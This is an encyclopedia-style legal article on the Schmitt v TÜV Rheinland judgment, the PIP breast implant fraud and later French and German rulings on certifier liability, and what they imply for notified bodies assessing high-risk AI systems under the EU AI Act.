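# Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland and the liability of AI conformity assessors

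## The breast implant fraud and the EU's private certifiers

*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (Case C-219/15) is a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the duties of the private companies that check medical devices before sale. The case arose from a fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had audited PIP for years and approved it every time. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for damages. The German courts needed to know what EU law required of TÜV and whom those requirements were meant to protect.

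EU law calls these certifiers "notified bodies". They are organisations, usually private, that member states designate to check products against EU law before sale. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, relies on them to check some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act has no rule on whether people harmed by such a system can sue the certifier that passed it, so lawyers look to *Schmitt* for guidance.

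### The fraud at PIP

PIP started in 1991 and soon sold its implants around the world. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, date the fraud to around 2000, when management began replacing the required medical silicone gel with a much cheaper industrial gel. Only some implants contained it, with no pattern to which ones. PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of the business records and falsified invoices so that it seemed to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. TÜV announced its audits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived.

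Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight TÜV assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008. TÜV made none of these visits unannounced, and during them it never physically inspected an implant or audited the business records. Other accounts, which cover 1997 to 2010, give thirteen audits.

The French supervisory agency received information about possible problems in 2009, and the fraud was discovered in March 2010. PIP's implants left the market at once, the company went bankrupt the same year, and several of its managers later went to prison. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. Early studies indicated that they ruptured and leaked gel more often than other implants, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed or replaced. Many countries had no adequate register of implants, so some women could not find out whether theirs came from PIP. Even women who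 knew they had PIP implants could not tell which gel was inside without surgery.

PIP was bankrupt and could not compensate the women who had received its implants. Its insurance policy with Allianz covered only damage that occurred in France. In 2020, in Case C-581/18, the Court of Justice held that the EU treaties' ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to that limit, which left a patient treated in Germany without cover. Other women sued their surgeons, their clinics or the national health agency, but had trouble with evidence, with which country's law applied and with defendants who could not pay. TÜV was solvent and had visited the factory, and PIP could not have sold the implants without its approval.

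### How an implant got its CE marking

The law in force at the time was the Medical Devices Directive (Directive 93/42/EEC), which Regulation (EU) 2017/745 has since replaced. The directive belonged to what the EU called the New Approach, a programme from the 1980s for letting goods move freely between member states. An implant went through these steps:

1. The directive laid down essential requirements, the general conditions that every device had to meet.
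2. A European standardisation body wrote a harmonised standard with the precise technical specifications. Once the European Commission had published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumed that a device which followed the standard met the requirements it covered. A manufacturer could prove compliance in some other way, but most chose the standard.
3. The manufacturer hired a notified body and paid for its work. Makers of low-risk products could skip this step and vouch for the product themselves, but makers of implants could not.
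4. The notified body audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its documented procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints. It also examined the design file for the device.
5. If the notified body was satisfied, it issued a certificate. The manufacturer could then put the CE marking on the implant, declaring that it met EU requirements, and sell it anywhere in the EU. The notified body came back from time to time to see whether the manufacturer still followed the approved quality system.

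This kind of procedure is called conformity assessment. No public authority had to examine the implant at any step. The state's role was to designate the notified body and then monitor it. Routine audits did little to detect fraud because they focused on procedures and documents, and PIP's documents described implants with the right gel.

### Schmitt's claim

Schmitt received her implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came out. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's official press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), she claimed €40,000 from TÜV for non-material damage and asked for a declaration that TÜV would be liable for any future material damage. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was not using an approved silicone if it had checked the company's delivery notes and invoices, but this argument was harder to make because PIP falsified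 its invoices.

The regional court in Frankenthal dismissed the claim in March 2013. It held that Schmitt had not shown any damage to her health, since a risk of rupture was not enough. It also held that she had not proved that her own implants contained industrial silicone, although she could have had them tested after their removal. Finally, it found that TÜV had done everything the directive required.

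The appeal court in Zweibrücken went further in January 2014. It reasoned that certification existed to let manufacturers market their products, so TÜV owed patients no duty in contract or in tort (the law of civil wrongs). The court also thought that, even if TÜV had owed a duty, the fraud was too sophisticated for it to have discovered with its powers. The legal scholars Rott and Glinski, whom Verbruggen and van Leeuwen cite, argued that the court had misread the directive's aim.

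Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, breach of a statute can give rise to a claim for damages only if the statute is a protective law, meaning that its purpose is to protect individuals such as the claimant. The German rules on medical devices implemented an EU directive, and only the Court of Justice could give a binding answer about the directive's purpose. So in 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, referred the case to Luxembourg. It asked whether notified bodies act to protect patients and can be liable to them without restriction. It also asked whether they must examine devices, read business records and make unannounced visits, either as a general rule or at least when they have cause.

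On 16 February 2017 the Court answered that a notified body has no general duty to do any of those three things, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may breach the requirements. It added that the notified body's involvement serves to protect patients, and left national law to determine when a culpable failure gives them a right to damages.

### Where the AI Act uses the same certifiers

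The AI Act builds on the New Legislative Framework, the successor to the New Approach. It uses the term "provider" instead of "manufacturer" for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A high-risk AI system must go through conformity assessment before it reaches the market. But only some of these assessments involve an outside assessor, and in the rest there is no certifier against whom to bring a *Schmitt*-style claim.

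A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For nearly all of them, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. For instance, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own software and affixes the CE marking. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may have a claim against the company or the employer, but no certifier is involved.

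Biometrics is the exception. The category covers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical traits) and emotion recognition. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that can stand in for them, may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which assesses its quality system and technical documentation, much as TÜV did with PIP. The provider may pick any notified body designated for the job. The amount of outside checking thus depends on how quickly the standards arrive, because once they exist, a provider that follows them can avoid the certifier.

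For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the Act replaces the notified body with a market surveillance authority. This is the public body that monitors products already on sale, and in this field it is normally a data protection authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes on the task for systems used by the EU's own institutions. Someone harmed by a wrongly approved police system would therefore be complaining about a public authority, and many countries apply different liability rules to public authorities.

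AI in regulated products is assessed differently. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment of that product. Medical devices are the obvious example, and most diagnostic software falls in this group. The provider follows the product law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements.

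However, a product does not need a certifier merely because it contains AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that manufacturers keep this option, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, object to the whole arrangement because the classification follows the risks that product law already recognised, which may have little to do with the risks that AI adds. The objection seems right to the extent that lawmakers drew up many of the product categories without machine learning in mind.

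The amendment also made the group smaller. It moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covers vehicles and aircraft, where sectoral law governs almost everything. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and any outside check will happen under that regulation. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

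A more unusual arrangement applies to systems that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, supervises directly. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If an AI company sold an emotion-recognition tool based on its own model, and the rules required an outside assessment, the AI Office would be responsible for that assessment. The Commission would have to entrust the work to a notified body, which would act on the Commission's behalf, but the provider would still pay the notified body directly. This arrangement has no exact parallel in the implant litigation, where TÜV had only its contract with PIP and its designation by Germany.

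Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models themselves, such as the ones behind chatbots. Only the Commission supervises these models, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has been able to evaluate them itself since 2 August 2026. A certifier may still come across such a model inside a high-risk system. The amendment's new list of specialisms for notified bodies has one entry for systems based on general-purpose models and another that includes AI agents.

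### The new dates and the shortage of certifiers

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers delayed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the assessment system.

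Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold by then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many AI systems will therefore be in use for years without any certifier having examined them.

There also appear to be very few certifiers to do the work, though the exact number in late 2026 is uncertain. The European Commission must publish a list of the bodies designated under the Act, according to its *Article 35* page. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in a statement on the new dates that designation could start only after further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

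Some companies have taken the earlier step of getting accredited. In March 2026 DEKRA, a German testing company, said it was the first company accredited to assess biometric AI systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council that month. Accreditation is a finding that a company is competent to do the work. To act as a notified body, the company also needs a member state to designate it and notify the Commission, and neither announcement amounts to that.

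As a stopgap, bodies already designated under the relevant product law may assess the AI in products covered by that law, provided that their earlier vetting covered certain of the AI Act's requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment's explanatory recitals describe this power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the product rules apply, though the operative article sets only the deadline for seeking designation.

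The rules for medical AI may change again before then. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on a reform of medical device law on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, warned the same day that the reform could mean fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act. Its members are paid for such checks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them. Still, an exemption could leave certifiers with fewer AI-specific requirements to check in medical devices, the area where the AI Act comes closest to the facts of *Schmitt*.

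## What a certifier must check

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the German court's questions about TÜV's duties before considering patients' rights. It began with Annex II of the Medical Devices Directive, which governed the procedure PIP had chosen.

The annex required notified bodies to examine the design file, audit the quality system and make sure the manufacturer kept to it. The Court found that the annex imposed no general duty to test devices, read business records or make unannounced visits.

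The directive did, however, give notified bodies the power to arrive unannounced, run tests, and demand any information they needed to decide whether a certificate should stand. Several of those who made submissions to the Court argued that these powers were optional and that notified bodies should have wide discretion over them.

The Court agreed only in part. Notified bodies had to meet strict requirements on independence and scientific competence, so they deserved some discretion. But Article 16(6) of the directive also obliged them to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct the problem. That obligation would be worthless if a notified body could lawfully do nothing when it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court therefore held that notified bodies have a general duty of diligence and, once there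 is evidence of non-conformity, must take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

On paper the threshold is low, because the evidence need only suggest that a device *may* breach the requirements. But the Court gave no examples of such evidence, and it did not say whether a notified body must look for it or whether the body is responsible when its auditors overlook evidence in front of them. National courts had to settle these points, and they disagreed in the PIP cases.

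### Why Schmitt lost in Germany

In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (22 June 2017), the Bundesgerichtshof held that TÜV had breached no duty and dismissed Schmitt's appeal. The court looked at what TÜV knew before December 2008, when Schmitt received her implants. The last of TÜV's eight visits before then was in March 2006. The appeal court had found that PIP changed its production process before each visit and showed the auditors only documents about the approved silicone.

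Schmitt's lawyers argued that several things should have made TÜV suspicious. They cited an American regulator's 2001 warning, but it concerned saline-filled implants, and TÜV learned of it only in 2011. They also cited a British report from December 2000, but it was about alternative fillings such as soya oil, not PIP's reliability. Finally, they argued that silicone implants were suspicious by nature, since they belonged to the highest risk class and a manufacturer could easily swap the silicone without anyone noticing. The court replied that this was only an abstract danger, which was not enough under the Luxembourg ruling.

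Other arguments came too late. Less than three weeks before the judgment, the lawyers added that the American warning had been on the regulator's website since 2001, where TÜV could have read it. They also cited a French agency's report to show that PIP had needed special monitoring from 2002. The Bundesgerichtshof reviews points of law and could not consider these new facts. The French report was already in the case file, but the lawyers had not explained its contents to the lower courts.

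The outcome therefore depended heavily on what Schmitt had pleaded. Her argument about delivery notes and invoices could succeed only if something else had already given TÜV reason to read them. The German judges did not consider PIP's gel purchase figures, which proved decisive in France.

### The missing gel in the French cases

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV had breached its duties, even though they could draw on the criminal investigation into PIP, in which investigators had questioned TÜV's auditors. A commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV in 2013, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, ordered a new trial, as the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The court interpreted *Schmitt* in more concrete terms than the Court of Justice had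 used, saying that when there is evidence of non-conformity, a notified body must check the devices, check the records of raw-material purchases or make unannounced visits.

Three appeal courts then reached different results in the first half of 2021. In January the Versailles court ruled for TÜV, rejecting claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden. In February the Aix court ruled against TÜV in a separate set of claims. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) describes this as the first appeal ruling to hold TÜV liable. In May the Paris court, which had received the case sent back in 2018, also found a breach, but only for a limited period.

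On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix and Paris courts' findings of breach. It quashed the Versailles ruling completely, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

The most important evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. The approved gel came from an American supplier, NuSil. In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), which reviewed the Aix ruling, the judges relied on these findings:

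- PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none.
- In 2004 it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain this gel, as many as in the previous three years together.
- TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. They told investigators that raw-material supplies were among the first things they looked at.
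- PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil gel.

The last finding contradicts Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account, in which PIP faked invoices to show the expected purchases of medical gel. If they are right, the records could have looked normal to an auditor, and the case against TÜV would be weaker. The French finding probably deserves more weight because it comes from the criminal investigation.

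TÜV replied that audits work by sampling. Auditors read some of the documents, question some of the staff and follow a few batches through production. Checking whether PIP had bought enough gel would have taken much more work. PIP bought eight silicone gels from NuSil, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one of them, count the implants made with it, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV said it would have had to do this only if it already had evidence of a problem with the gel.

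The Aix court had called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and the Cour de cassation upheld its conclusion. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The Aix court added that TÜV could simply have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV's argument has some force for 2002 and 2003, when a shortfall might have been hard to spot among the other orders. It is much weaker for 2004. To make 20,000 implants without buying any gel, PIP would have needed a stockpile equal to three years of earlier production, and an auditor could have asked to see it.

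The French result is still somewhat circular, because notified bodies need not read business records until they have evidence of non-conformity, and here the evidence came from business records. The French courts avoided the problem because TÜV's auditors had looked at purchasing. Skipping purchasing could itself have been a breach, since it was part of the quality system that TÜV had to audit, so a certifier is not necessarily safer if it looks at less.

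### Deviations that the auditors played down

The Paris case added evidence that the auditors had repeatedly found PIP was not following its approved quality system, as the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) records. There were significant problems with sterilisation, monitoring of incidents that harmed patients, and complaint handling. At one point the auditors could not check a complaints database that PIP had set up in February 2006.

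Auditors from TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company and subcontractor of TÜV, took part in nearly all the audits. The Paris court found that they had played down these deviations and recommended that PIP keep its certification. It also found that the French company had grown too close to PIP and had even set the fee PIP paid to the notified body.

TÜV answered that PIP had corrected each deviation and that none concerned the gel. It also argued that an unannounced visit is not a police search and would not necessarily have exposed the fraud. The Paris court held that neither sampling nor corrective action could excuse TÜV when significant problems kept coming back. It had no doubt that a surprise visit would have uncovered the drums of industrial gel. The Cour de cassation upheld this reasoning.

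Sterilisation problems are weaker evidence of a gel fraud than missing gel purchases. But a notified body can have a duty to act without suspecting fraud. An improperly sterilised device may also breach the requirements, and the notified body could have found the industrial gel by chance during a visit to investigate.

The French and German rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to. The Aix court had said that the duty of vigilance is stronger for products suspected of being risky, which is hard to reconcile with the German view of abstract danger. TÜV challenged that court's reliance on earlier suspensions of silicone implants and on incident reports, but the Cour de cassation treated those points as unnecessary to the result. It upheld the finding of breach because of the purchasing records, which the German judges had not considered.

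TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. This is compatible with the civil rulings, since a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

### Why the date of the breach matters

A certifier's failure can have harmed only women whose implants would otherwise have been off the market. If TÜV should have acted in November 2004, a woman who received PIP implants in 2005 may have a claim. If it had no reason to act until September 2006, she does not, because PIP would lawfully have kept its certificate until then. A woman who received her implants in 2003 has no claim on either date.

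The Paris court chose 1 September 2006. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that this affected several hundred of the 2,500 women in the case, including Colombians, Venezuelans and Britons. TÜV complained that the court had identified no evidence that required a visit on that date.

The Cour de cassation found that the Paris court had contradicted itself. The Paris court had accepted that gel purchases were too low before September 2006 and nil in 2004, and that this was evidence of non-conformity, yet it held that TÜV had no reason to make an unannounced visit until 2006. Only J&D Medicals, a Bulgarian distributor of the implants, had successfully raised this point, so the Cour de cassation formally set aside the 2006 date for that company alone.

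The Aix court had made the opposite mistake by holding TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases at the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of breach but quashed the awards. It sent these cases to the appeal court in Lyon, whose rulings the parties could appeal again.

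Schmitt's own operation came well after both dates. On the French findings, TÜV was already in breach by then.

Later French rulings took the same view. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Great Britain, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024). The court held that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch, dating from 2002, between gel orders and implants. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more decisions of the Cour de cassation, from 31 January and 5 June 2024. Both accepted that the certifier could be liable for not carrying out unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

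### The duties in the newer laws

Regulation (EU) 2017/745 replaced the directive and turned several of its optional powers into duties. Annex VII of the AI Act sets out the notified body's tasks for biometric systems that go through outside assessment.

| | 1993 directive (Annex II) | 2017 regulation (Annex IX) | AI Act (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine audits | Periodic | At least once a year | Periodic |
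| Unannounced visits | Optional | At least once every five years | No provision |
| Product tests | Optional | Compulsory, on samples, at unannounced audits | Compulsory if the provider's own tests are unsatisfactory; optional at audits |
| Materials or data | Power to demand information | For the highest-risk devices, a comparison of materials with finished products where appropriate | Access to training, validation and test data where relevant; access to the model as a last resort |

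TÜV said that comparing materials with finished products went beyond an ordinary audit. For breast implants, a notified body must now consider making that comparison at every surveillance assessment. A certifier that missed a year without any purchases could no longer argue that it had not been asked to compare the quantities.

Under Annex VII, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality system for designing, developing and testing AI. It then examines the technical documentation for the particular system. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data only where relevant and necessary. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking the system, and it must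 give reasons for its request.

After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may run additional tests on the system. The provider must give the notified body access to the premises where the system is designed, developed and tested. Annex VII does not specify how often audits must take place or whether any should be unannounced.

A court would probably read the *Schmitt* duty to act on evidence into the AI Act as well. The Court of Justice derived that duty from the notified body's supervisory tasks and its obligation to withdraw certificates, and the AI Act has both. Article 44 requires the notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem. A certifier could argue that lawmakers knew about the PIP fraud and chose not to require surprise visits for AI. That would be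 a good argument against a general duty to make such visits, but it would not remove the duty to act on evidence.

AI in medical devices faces stricter checks. The certifier follows the medical device rules and also applies the AI Act's provisions on data, models and tests. Because the medical device rules include unannounced audits, a diagnostic system can face checks that the AI Act does not require for a facial recognition system.

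### What would count as evidence for AI

Until these assessments become compulsory, the implant litigation is the best guide. One lesson from Germany is that general worries about AI would not be enough to require a certifier to investigate further. It is well known that facial recognition can be less accurate for some groups, but this is an abstract danger until something suggests that a particular system has the problem.

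The provider's test results could supply that evidence. Suppose the technical documentation shows that a system wrongly matches people from one ethnic group several times as often as others. The certifier has these figures in its file, just as TÜV's auditors had access to the purchasing records. But the figures are harder to interpret than records showing no gel purchases for a year, because the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and measures against harmful bias without setting a maximum gap between groups. Harmonised standards may eventually provide clearer limits. Until then, a certifier that finds a large unexplained gap should at least ask for further tests.

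Missing test results may be more telling. If a provider plans to sell a system for use on all adults but has no test results for people over 70, the certifier can see the problem without a numerical limit. It could also compare the amount of training data the provider declared with the amount recorded in the training logs. A large mismatch would suggest that the provider had used data it had not disclosed.

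A certifier may not learn of incidents involving the products it certified. TÜV argued that the law did not entitle it to receive reports of ruptured implants, and that PIP's reported rupture rate of about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007 was normal for the industry. Under the AI Act, providers report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, not to the notified body. They must also inform the notified body if they become aware that a certified system presents a risk, but a provider that hides incidents from the authority is unlikely to report them to its certifier.

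A few errors would also prove little if the provider never claimed the system was perfect, but an error rate well above the declared one would be much stronger evidence. A complaints system that did not work would also be much stronger evidence, even if the certifier had never seen an individual complaint. The Paris court treated PIP's poor complaint handling as evidence against TÜV.

It is less clear whether certifiers must monitor public information. The German judges never decided whether TÜV should have read the American regulator's website, because Schmitt's lawyers raised the point too late. The same question would arise if a published study showed that a certified AI system failed. The question is harder still when the evidence concerns a related product. The American warning concerned PIP's saline implants, which had a different filling from the implants in Schmitt's case. Two AI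 systems built on the same general-purpose model have more in common, so a serious fault in one could be evidence about the other if it came from the shared model.

The closest parallel to the swapped gel is a model update that the notified body has not assessed. Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is needed. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are exempt if the provider described them in advance and the notified body assessed them.

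If an auditor finds that customers are using a version other than the certified one, and no exception applies, the certifier has evidence that it may have approved something other than the product on sale. Comparing version records would usually be easier than reconciling PIP's gel purchases. If another company supplies the underlying model, the certifier could also ask that company when it last changed the model, as TÜV could have asked NuSil about its deliveries.

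## When an injured person can sue a certifier

In *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a certifier's duty under EU law as separate from an injured person's right to sue it. A certifier that ignores evidence of non-conformity breaches that duty, but the people harmed do not automatically have a claim against it.

### Protection without a right to damages

The Court readily concluded that a notified body's work under the Medical Devices Directive serves to protect a device's final recipients. The directive's preamble stated that patients, users and third parties should have a high level of protection. Manufacturers had the main responsibility for safe devices, but member states and notified bodies also had duties with the same protective purpose.

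On damages, the Court relied on *Peter Paul* (Case C-222/02), its 2004 judgment on bank supervision. Depositors had lost savings in a failed German bank and sued the state for poor supervision. EU directives required states to supervise banks, partly to protect depositors. The Court held that this did not necessarily give depositors a right to damages when supervision failed, especially as no provision granted one. It applied the same reasoning to patients in *Schmitt*, because the Medical Devices Directive had no rules on the civil liability of notified bodies.

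The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state covered their liability or did the checks itself. In her advisory opinion to the Court, *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, Sharpston (2016) thought this clearly showed that lawmakers expected some kind of liability. The Court replied that an insurance requirement alone could not oblige member states to guarantee patients compensation. Both can be right, because a certifier also needs insurance against claims by its own clients, such as a manufacturer whose product it wrongly rejects.

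National law therefore decides when a patient can claim, subject to two principles. Under the principle of equivalence, national rules must not treat claims based on EU law less favourably than similar domestic claims. Under the principle of effectiveness, they must not make claims based on EU law practically impossible or excessively difficult. A time limit that expired before any patient could have learned of the fraud would probably breach the principle of effectiveness.

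### The dispute over *Peter Paul*

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen object that in *Schmitt* the Court applied only the first half of its reasoning from *Peter Paul*. In *Peter Paul* it looked for an express right to damages and found none, then asked whether the banking directives could work properly without common rules on supervisors' liability, and decided that they could. In *Schmitt* it never asked whether the device rules could protect patients if certifiers did not have to pay for their failures.

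According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, the legal scholar Norbert Reich thought that *Peter Paul* should not apply to notified bodies at all. The banking directives aimed to create a single licence for banks across the EU, and he argued that making supervisors liable would have worked against that aim. Liability for certifiers would support the device directive's aim of protecting patients. Sharpston also rejected the German government's attempt to extend *Peter Paul* to medical devices.

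Verbruggen and van Leeuwen add that it was somewhat artificial for the Court to separate a duty to protect someone from that person's right to a remedy. In its case law on free movement, the Court has treated the right to compensation as a natural consequence of a directly effective duty. They also find the Court's reference to equivalence and effectiveness puzzling, because these principles normally protect rights that EU law grants, and the Court had just held that EU law granted patients no right to damages. They suggest that the directive may have given patients an "abstract" right to protection, but suspect that the Court mainly wanted to keep some control over an area it had left to national law.

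The best argument for the Court's restraint is that lawmakers had not written any liability rules. A right to damages needs rules on fault, proof, recoverable losses and time limits, and the Court would have had to invent them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen also acknowledge that the New Approach was mainly a programme for free trade in goods. They suggest the judges may have thought it enough to confirm the directive's protective aim, since the claim under German tort law depended on that aim.

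Ireland warned of serious economic consequences if notified bodies suddenly became liable, and asked the Court to limit any such ruling to the future. Sharpston saw merit in this, because existing insurance policies might not cover claims by patients. The Court found no EU right to damages, so it did not need to decide the point.

Sharpston thought it entirely appropriate for national law to make notified bodies liable to patients for culpable breaches. The German government had argued against this by citing *Yonemoto*, a case about an importer of machinery. The Court held in that case that a member state could not make an importer guarantee that a machine met EU safety requirements, but could enforce the importer's own specific duties. Sharpston reasoned that if a state could enforce an importer's duties, it could certainly enforce those of a notified body, which has a much larger role.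 On this view, a certifier is liable for its own checks while the manufacturer remains responsible for the product.

The Court's restraint is defensible on the directive's text, but it means that two women with the same implants, harmed by the same failure, can have different rights depending on which country's law applies.

### The German route

In 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof found no breach in Schmitt's case, so it did not have to decide whether patients could sue TÜV. It decided that question in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a case brought by a public health insurer that had paid for further surgery on 26 women with PIP implants. The insurer argued that the women's claims had passed to it by law. It sought €50,287.15 and a declaration that TÜV was liable for any further costs, including those of members the insurer had not yet identified.

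TÜV denied any breach. The lower courts had dismissed the claim without examining TÜV's conduct because they thought it owed the women no duty. The Bundesgerichtshof therefore assumed for the appeal that TÜV had breached its duties, and asked whether the women could sue over such a breach.

The insurer first relied on TÜV's contract with PIP. German law sometimes allows an outsider to claim damages for breach of a contract between two other parties, for example when someone commissions an expert report to show to a third person, who then makes a financial decision based on it. The court held that certification was different because PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, not to protect future patients. The women had not dealt with TÜV, and nothing suggested that they had chosen their implants because of its work. The CE marking did not change this, because the court regarded it as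 a legal condition for selling any such device, not as a special seal of quality.

The tort claim was more successful. A protective law may have other purposes besides protecting individuals, but a right to damages must make sense within the liability system as a whole. The law must also cover the kind of harm and victim involved. The German device rules met these conditions. They incorporated the directive, whose protective aim the Court of Justice had confirmed, and the German act's stated purpose was to protect patients, users and others.

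The Bundesgerichtshof said that notified bodies share the task of protecting patients, which answers a possible argument by TÜV that safe implants were PIP's responsibility. Notified bodies must be independent of the manufacturer that pays them, must keep checking after the first certificate, and can withdraw it much as a public authority could. PIP's insolvency was not enough to make TÜV liable, but German tort law already allowed claims against parties other than the manufacturer if they had failed to make required checks. The court cited a 2006 decision that an importer of work equipment could be liable for not testing samples.

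The court also compared TÜV with a state regulator. If a public authority approves a dangerous medicine through a breach of duty, patients can claim against the state, at least when they cannot recover elsewhere. For medical devices, certification replaces that kind of approval. The court thought that exempting private certifiers from liability would undermine the certification procedure.

The Bundesgerichtshof's last reason concerned incentives. A manufacturer can sue a certifier that wrongly refuses a certificate and delays a profitable product. If patients could not sue over a wrongly granted certificate, a certifier in doubt would have a financial reason to approve the product. The court concluded that certifiers must face claims for careless approvals as well as for excessive strictness. This argument is strong, but it assumes that patients can discover a careless approval and prove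 it.

The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had to examine whether TÜV had breached its duties and caused the losses. The insurer alleged, for instance, that TÜV had failed to follow up irregularities dating back to 1996. The appeal court also had to check that the implants had been sold or first used in Germany, because the German rules cover only those. It is unclear how the case ended. The judgment establishes that patients can sue a notified body in Germany, but not that TÜV owed anyone money.

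### The French route

Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it. French law has no concept of protective law, so once the French courts had found that TÜV breached its duties, the claimants did not have to show that the directive was meant to protect them.

The same rule applied to TÜV's subcontractor, TÜV Rheinland France, which argued that only the notified body could decide on certificates and surprise visits. The Cour de cassation still upheld the ruling against the subcontractor in May 2023, because someone outside a contract can sue in tort if they suffer damage from a breach of it. A laboratory that tests an AI system for a notified body could be liable in the same way.

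French judges also took a much wider view of loss than the Frankenthal court did in Schmitt's case. In the Paris cases, many women received provisional payments of €3,000 for anxiety and another €3,000 for moral harm. TÜV objected that each woman should have to prove her own distress, that some implants contained the approved gel, and that the two payments covered the same harm.

The Cour de cassation rejected these objections. Health authorities had told the women to have regular check-ups, and some had advised removal even without symptoms. The women faced uncertainty and a higher risk of complications, which was enough to establish anxiety for each of them. The moral harm was separate because it came from learning of the fraud and from the violation of their right to respect for their health. A Romanian distributor, J&D Aestheticals, also received a provisional €3,000 for damage to its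 reputation.

Women and distributors outside the EU could claim too. TÜV argued that the CE marking only permits sales within the European market, and that foreign authorities had made their own decisions to admit the implants. The Cour de cassation accepted the Paris court's answer that people elsewhere also trust the marking. After the French authorities warned about the implants in 2010, authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued their own warnings, suspended sales or advised distributors to stop. The judges inferred that sales there would have ended earlier if TÜV had done its job.

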